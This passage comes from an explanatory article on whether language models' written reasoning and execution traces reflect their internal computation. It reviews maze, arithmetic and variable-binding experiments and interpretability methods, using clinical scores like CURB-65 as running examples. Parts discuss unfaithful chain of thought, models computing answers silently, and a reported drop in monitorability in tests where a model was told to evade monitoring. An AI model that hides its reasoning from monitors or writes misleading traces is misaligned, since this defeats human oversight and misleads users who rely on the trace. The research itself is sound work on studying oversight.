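| No loops | Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct traces and paths | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces and correct paths | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace, more often on hard mazes. In a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the model found a correct path for only 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and 51.8% of those paths came with a valid trace.

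This alone is fairly weak evidence that a model ignores its trace. A single illegal line makes a trace invalid, but a trace can have hundreds of lines, and the others may still have helped the model find the path. The researchers didn't change any lines to see whether the path would change.

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct path, so they can't have found the path through the search described in the text. Yet they did much better than the model trained on paths alone, which solved only 10% of the mazes without loops. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, whatever it seems to mean to a person. They also found that accuracy first fell and then recovered as they swapped a larger share of the traces, so the consistency of the traces seems to have mattered more than their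 correctness.

They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, nearly all the traces stayed valid. Rewarding answers alone can make traces much less reliable, but it doesn't always.

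Long traces weren't a reliable sign of a hard problem either. For the model trained on mazes without loops, trace length closely followed the length of the real A* search on new mazes of that type (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02.

### What small models can show about large ones

Except for Cohen and Cohen's, these experiments mainly used small models that the researchers had trained for one narrow task. This gave them control that nobody has over a commercial model. They knew the correct trace for every problem, chose how many errors the training data contained, and could retrain the same model with one change. Zhu and colleagues say that in ordinary datasets such as GSM8K, even identifying the intermediate values is difficult.

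The experiments show that training can produce irrelevant traces, but not how often it does. A model trained only on swapped traces will write irrelevant ones, but no company would train a medical assistant that way. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and report largely similar results. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on training from scratch, though the fine-tuning data still came from the same artificial set-up. The researchers claim only that intermediate text doesn't need to have a meaning people can interpret, not that it never has one.

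Larger models could be more or less prone to this problem. They are trained on huge numbers of texts in which the conclusion follows from the steps, which may encourage stepwise reasoning. But they can also do more in a single pass through the network, so they have more opportunities for shortcuts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters skips the digits when it multiplies by 1, and a much larger one may be able to skip all five criteria of CURB-65 and infer the answer from the patient's old age and low diastolic pressure.

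The tests transfer to large models more easily than the results do. Cohen and Cohen's procedure needs no access to the network, because the tester only prompts the model to complete a partial trace. The procedure is harder to apply to models that reason at length before they write the trace. If a tester changes the urea in the trace but the earlier reasoning still contains the original value, the model can read it there, as with the missing sport. The tester would have to change the value in both places, which isn't possible if the provider hides the reasoning.

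### When a task requires the written steps

The strongest reason to expect large models' written reasoning to be informative is that some tasks are too hard without it. When a calculation is too long for one pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpads, so those results should be visible in the text. For example, a model can hardly multiply two eight-digit numbers without written steps, though it may be able to guess a CURB-65 score.

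METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether an automated monitor could tell from a model's written reasoning that it had used a clue (*June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). The models were given questions they couldn't feasibly answer without the clue. When a model needed chain of thought to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that the model had used it.

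This may explain why the hint tests gave such discouraging results. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one commenter points out that noticing a hint and choosing the suggested option takes so little computation that the network can do it without writing anything. The commenter therefore thinks the study provides little evidence about behaviour that requires longer reasoning.

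Anthropic also found in the study that the models' reasoning was on average less faithful on harder questions. This is compatible with METR's result, despite seeming to contradict it, because METR's result concerns clues that themselves take work to use. A harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use. If the prompt gives the answer as C, choosing C is as easy for a question in advanced chemistry as for one about the capital of France. The difficulty of a question is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needed its written steps.

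The multiplication experiment fits the argument from necessity quite well. The model couldn't multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, and most changes to those steps carried through to the answer. The shortcuts were mostly in multiplications by 0 and 1, where the model didn't need the steps.

The maze experiment shows a limit of the argument, because a model can need the text without relying on its apparent meaning. Models that wrote swapped traces did far better than the model trained without traces, so the text apparently helped, but it didn't describe how they found the path. METR's experiment is more relevant to ordinary models because the monitor had to find the information in the reasoning itself, but it is still evidence about particular models at a particular time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra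 compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes related findings as based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

A tester can get some idea of whether the written steps are necessary for a particular rule by having the model give only the result for a set of patients. If it does about as well as it does with a trace, the argument from necessity gives no reason to trust that the trace produced the score. That outcome is likely for a short rule such as CURB-65 but much less likely for EuroSCORE II, which has many weighted terms. Even for EuroSCORE II, the argument applies only to correct results, and most of the models in the Berlin study usually gave totals that didn't follow from the components they had listed.

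## What the network computes while it carries out a procedure

Changing a value in a trace can show whether the later text depends on it, but not how the network produced the value. To find that out, researchers have to look at the network's activations.

In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular value from the activations, such as the number stored in a variable. If the probe predicts the value correctly on texts it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about that value. In a causal intervention, they change the activations while the model is running and see how the output is affected. The most common kind is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

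Finding a value with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a value that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The probe may also compute the value itself. If the activations contain a patient's age of 71, a probe could learn to compare it with 65 and report a point for age that the model never calculated.

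Patching can test whether the model uses the information. Suppose the prompt states the respiratory-rate criterion of CURB-65 and asks the model to write A if the patient gets the point and B if not. The base prompt gives a rate of 28 and the donor prompt a rate of 30. *Test, then Route* (2026), which applies patching to if-then rules stated in the prompt, measures the effect of copying the donor's activations at one layer as

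$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

where LD is how much higher the network scores A than B. If R is 0, the patch had no effect, and if R is 1, it moved the preference all the way to the donor's. Repeating the test at every layer shows where in the network the copied information affects the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

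In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model usually responds to several unrelated things, they built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million replacement units, called features. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers traced how features influenced each other on a particular prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

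Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

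When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

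The model gave this explanation after its one-word answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might well have used the written steps, as the small model in Zhu and colleagues' multiplication experiment usually did.

The table-like feature also turned up in texts that don't look like sums. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature and doesn't merely contain it.

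It is less clear how often models work this way. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. Even in these examples, the diagrams cover only a small part of what the network does.

### Numbers on a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a simple formula describes the activations for a number $a$ quite well. It combines nine terms, one for the number itself and two for each of four circles:

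$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, counting up by ten completes one turn, so all numbers with the same last digit share a position. A network can then add two numbers by adding their angles. For example, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which is the position of 95.

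To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, such as 20 + 59, and replaced the activations for 20 with those the formula gives for 36. This raised the score of the answer 95 almost as much as the real activations for 36 did (7.21 compared with 8.34, averaged over many such pairs). A formula made of powers of $a$ raised it by only 3.09.

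They also found where each stage takes place in GPT-J. Layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two numbers together at the last token, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and the later layers turn this into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers. They suspect the network uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, possibly alongside other methods. They cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. The formula did less well on multiplication by 1.5, so it may be of little use for understanding a step such as converting a BUN to mmol/L.

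Neither account of addition resembles carrying. The two may partly describe the same thing, because a circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit and the other terms could supply the rough size. This is only a guess, since the models and methods were different.

Now suppose that a simulated trace contains this line:

```
add_with_carry(36, 59) returned 95
```

The value is right, and anyone can check it, but the network may not have used the method that the step's name describes. This hardly matters for a single patient's score, but it matters for predicting how the model will do on other sums. A person who can carry correctly in 36 + 59 will probably manage 87 + 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models had more trouble with larger numbers, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right overall. One correct line is therefore weaker evidence about the next than the step's name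 suggests.

### Whether the network tracks the program's state

The network might track the variables' values internally while it writes a simulated trace, or it might produce plausible lines without tracking them.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) looked for such values in a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 500,000 short programs in Karel. Karel is a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, from before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The training data did not include the intermediate grids. Of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids, 92.4% were correct.

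While the model wrote a program, probes estimated from its internal state where the robot would be at that point, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The simplest probe was right 63.2% of the time and the most flexible one 82.3%.

This could have happened even if the activations contained only the starting grid and the list of commands, because a probe could learn to follow the commands itself. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands mean, recalculated the robot's path, and trained new probes on the same activations. One version swapped left and right turns, and the other changed every command, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". If the activations held only the grid and commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

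| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every command changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and it fell further when the new meanings had less in common with the real ones. The activations therefore seem to represent something about the robot's actual state. But the most flexible probe still got 76.1% right with meanings that the model had never learned, so 82.3% greatly overstates how much the model itself must have worked out. The experiment also didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show that the model used the robot's position to choose the next command. The same caution applies to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which uses linear probes to find representations of programs in models trained as coding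 agents.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on activations. Variable binding means associating a name with a value, as when a program stores 5.355 under `urea_mmol_l` and uses it several lines later. They trained a network with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs, in which 16 lines assign a digit or another variable to a variable and the last line asks for one variable's value. A shortened example is:

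```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

To get the answer, 8, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b and ignore k. The chains in the training programs had up to four assignments.

The network learned this in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned to pick a digit from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tend to start near the top. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

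To find out how the network did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain, for instance from 8 to 5, and copied activations from the changed program into a run on the original. If copying an activation made the network answer 5, that activation must have carried the digit. This let them follow the digit from line to line through layers 6 to 9, and then to the end of the program. They also identified a small part of the activations that represents values and another that represents variable names. Swapping only these parts had the expected effect in 92.17% of cases for values and 87.08% for names.

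But a linear probe could read the complete list of variables and values from a single activation only 8.90% of the time. For individual variables that had a value, it was right at most 30.87% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network passes along the values it needs instead of keeping a full list. Someone relying on the probe would have concluded that the network didn't track the variables at all, so a failed probe can mislead as much as a successful one.

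The trained network also kept the early shortcut. When the digit was on the first line, the network usually copied it to the end in an early layer, without following the chain. This gave the right answer on programs of the usual length, but accuracy in these cases dropped sharply on programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the digit was further down, the network could follow chains of up to 13 assignments, far longer than any it had seen in training.

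A correct trace for the example would be the same whichever mechanism the network used. A tester without access to the activations could look for such shortcuts by reordering the lines or adding irrelevant ones, which shouldn't change the result. Larger models can also combine a shortcut with a chain of steps. Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas and a more direct association when Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

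### Intermediate values that never reach the text

Much larger models can work through several steps without writing any of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper behind Anthropic's post, introduces a way to read some of these steps, called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer, at the same token or a later one:

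$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They average this over the tokens of a thousand prompts. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation then gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, though the model may never write any of them.

When asked for the result of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In its activations, 21 was the first of these values to rank highest, around 70% of the way through the network, followed by 42 and then by 49 in the last layers. A trace would list the same values in the same order. Activation patching confirmed that the calculation depends on these layers.

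In another test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the text. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first.

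Swapping number words worked poorly. The model may handle small whole numbers differently, or the lens may not match how the model represents them. This is a serious gap when using the lens to check a scoring rule like CURB-65, which consists mostly of small whole numbers.

The lens can also show a word that the model isn't using for its task. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

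Line lengths gave the opposite result. The model could continue a text and break the lines at about the right width even though no count appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65, but not where it broke the lines. A value that is missing from the lens can therefore still affect the output.

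Models can also calculate one thing while writing another. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". A model could similarly determine a CURB-65 score while it is still writing the line about confusion. But Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to calculate silently, so the experiment doesn't establish that this happens in ordinary traces.

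A model trained on execution traces can also learn to leave steps out of the text. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) can jump to a later line of a program and predict the variables there. The text then doesn't show whether the network worked through the skipped lines.

### Reading the input and choosing the program

If Python runs the code, the reader doesn't need to know whether the network adds by carrying digits or by rotating numbers on a circle. But the execution trace doesn't show how the model read the input or why it wrote that program.

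When the model set `confusion = False` for the invented CURB-65 patient, it may have weighed "muddled last night" against "oriented now", or it may have used only "oriented now". A researcher could test this by copying in activations from a note without "muddled last night" and checking whether the value changes. Finding the word "confused" in the activations wouldn't show how the model set the value, because the model might not use that word here, just as it didn't need the word "Spanish" to continue a Spanish text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a follow-up question about a patient, but they describe the case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and present it as a proof of concept.

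The activations may also contain a warning that is missing from the program and the trace. Anthropic reports that "ERROR" appears in the lens when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. A useful experiment would test whether something similar happens when a model writes a program that compares a value in mg/dL with a threshold in mmol/L. Outside researchers could run it only on open models, because they need access to the activations.

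Research on how models choose a program is more recent. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes an internal state that represents a programming strategy, such as repeating a step in a loop. When the researchers moved this state from one prompt to another, the model often wrote exactly the program it would have written if the prompt had asked for that strategy. In one case, a state taken from a prompt about Haskell led the model to write a Java loop in a Haskell-like style, so the state also carried some information about the programming language it came from.

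Two such programs can return the same result for every input, in which case the choice between them doesn't matter to the patient, but the choice of threshold does. If a model writes `bun_mg_dl > 20`, the trace is the same whether it recalled the version of CURB-65 with that limit or converted 7 mmol/L to 19.6 and rounded up, and it may have done either.
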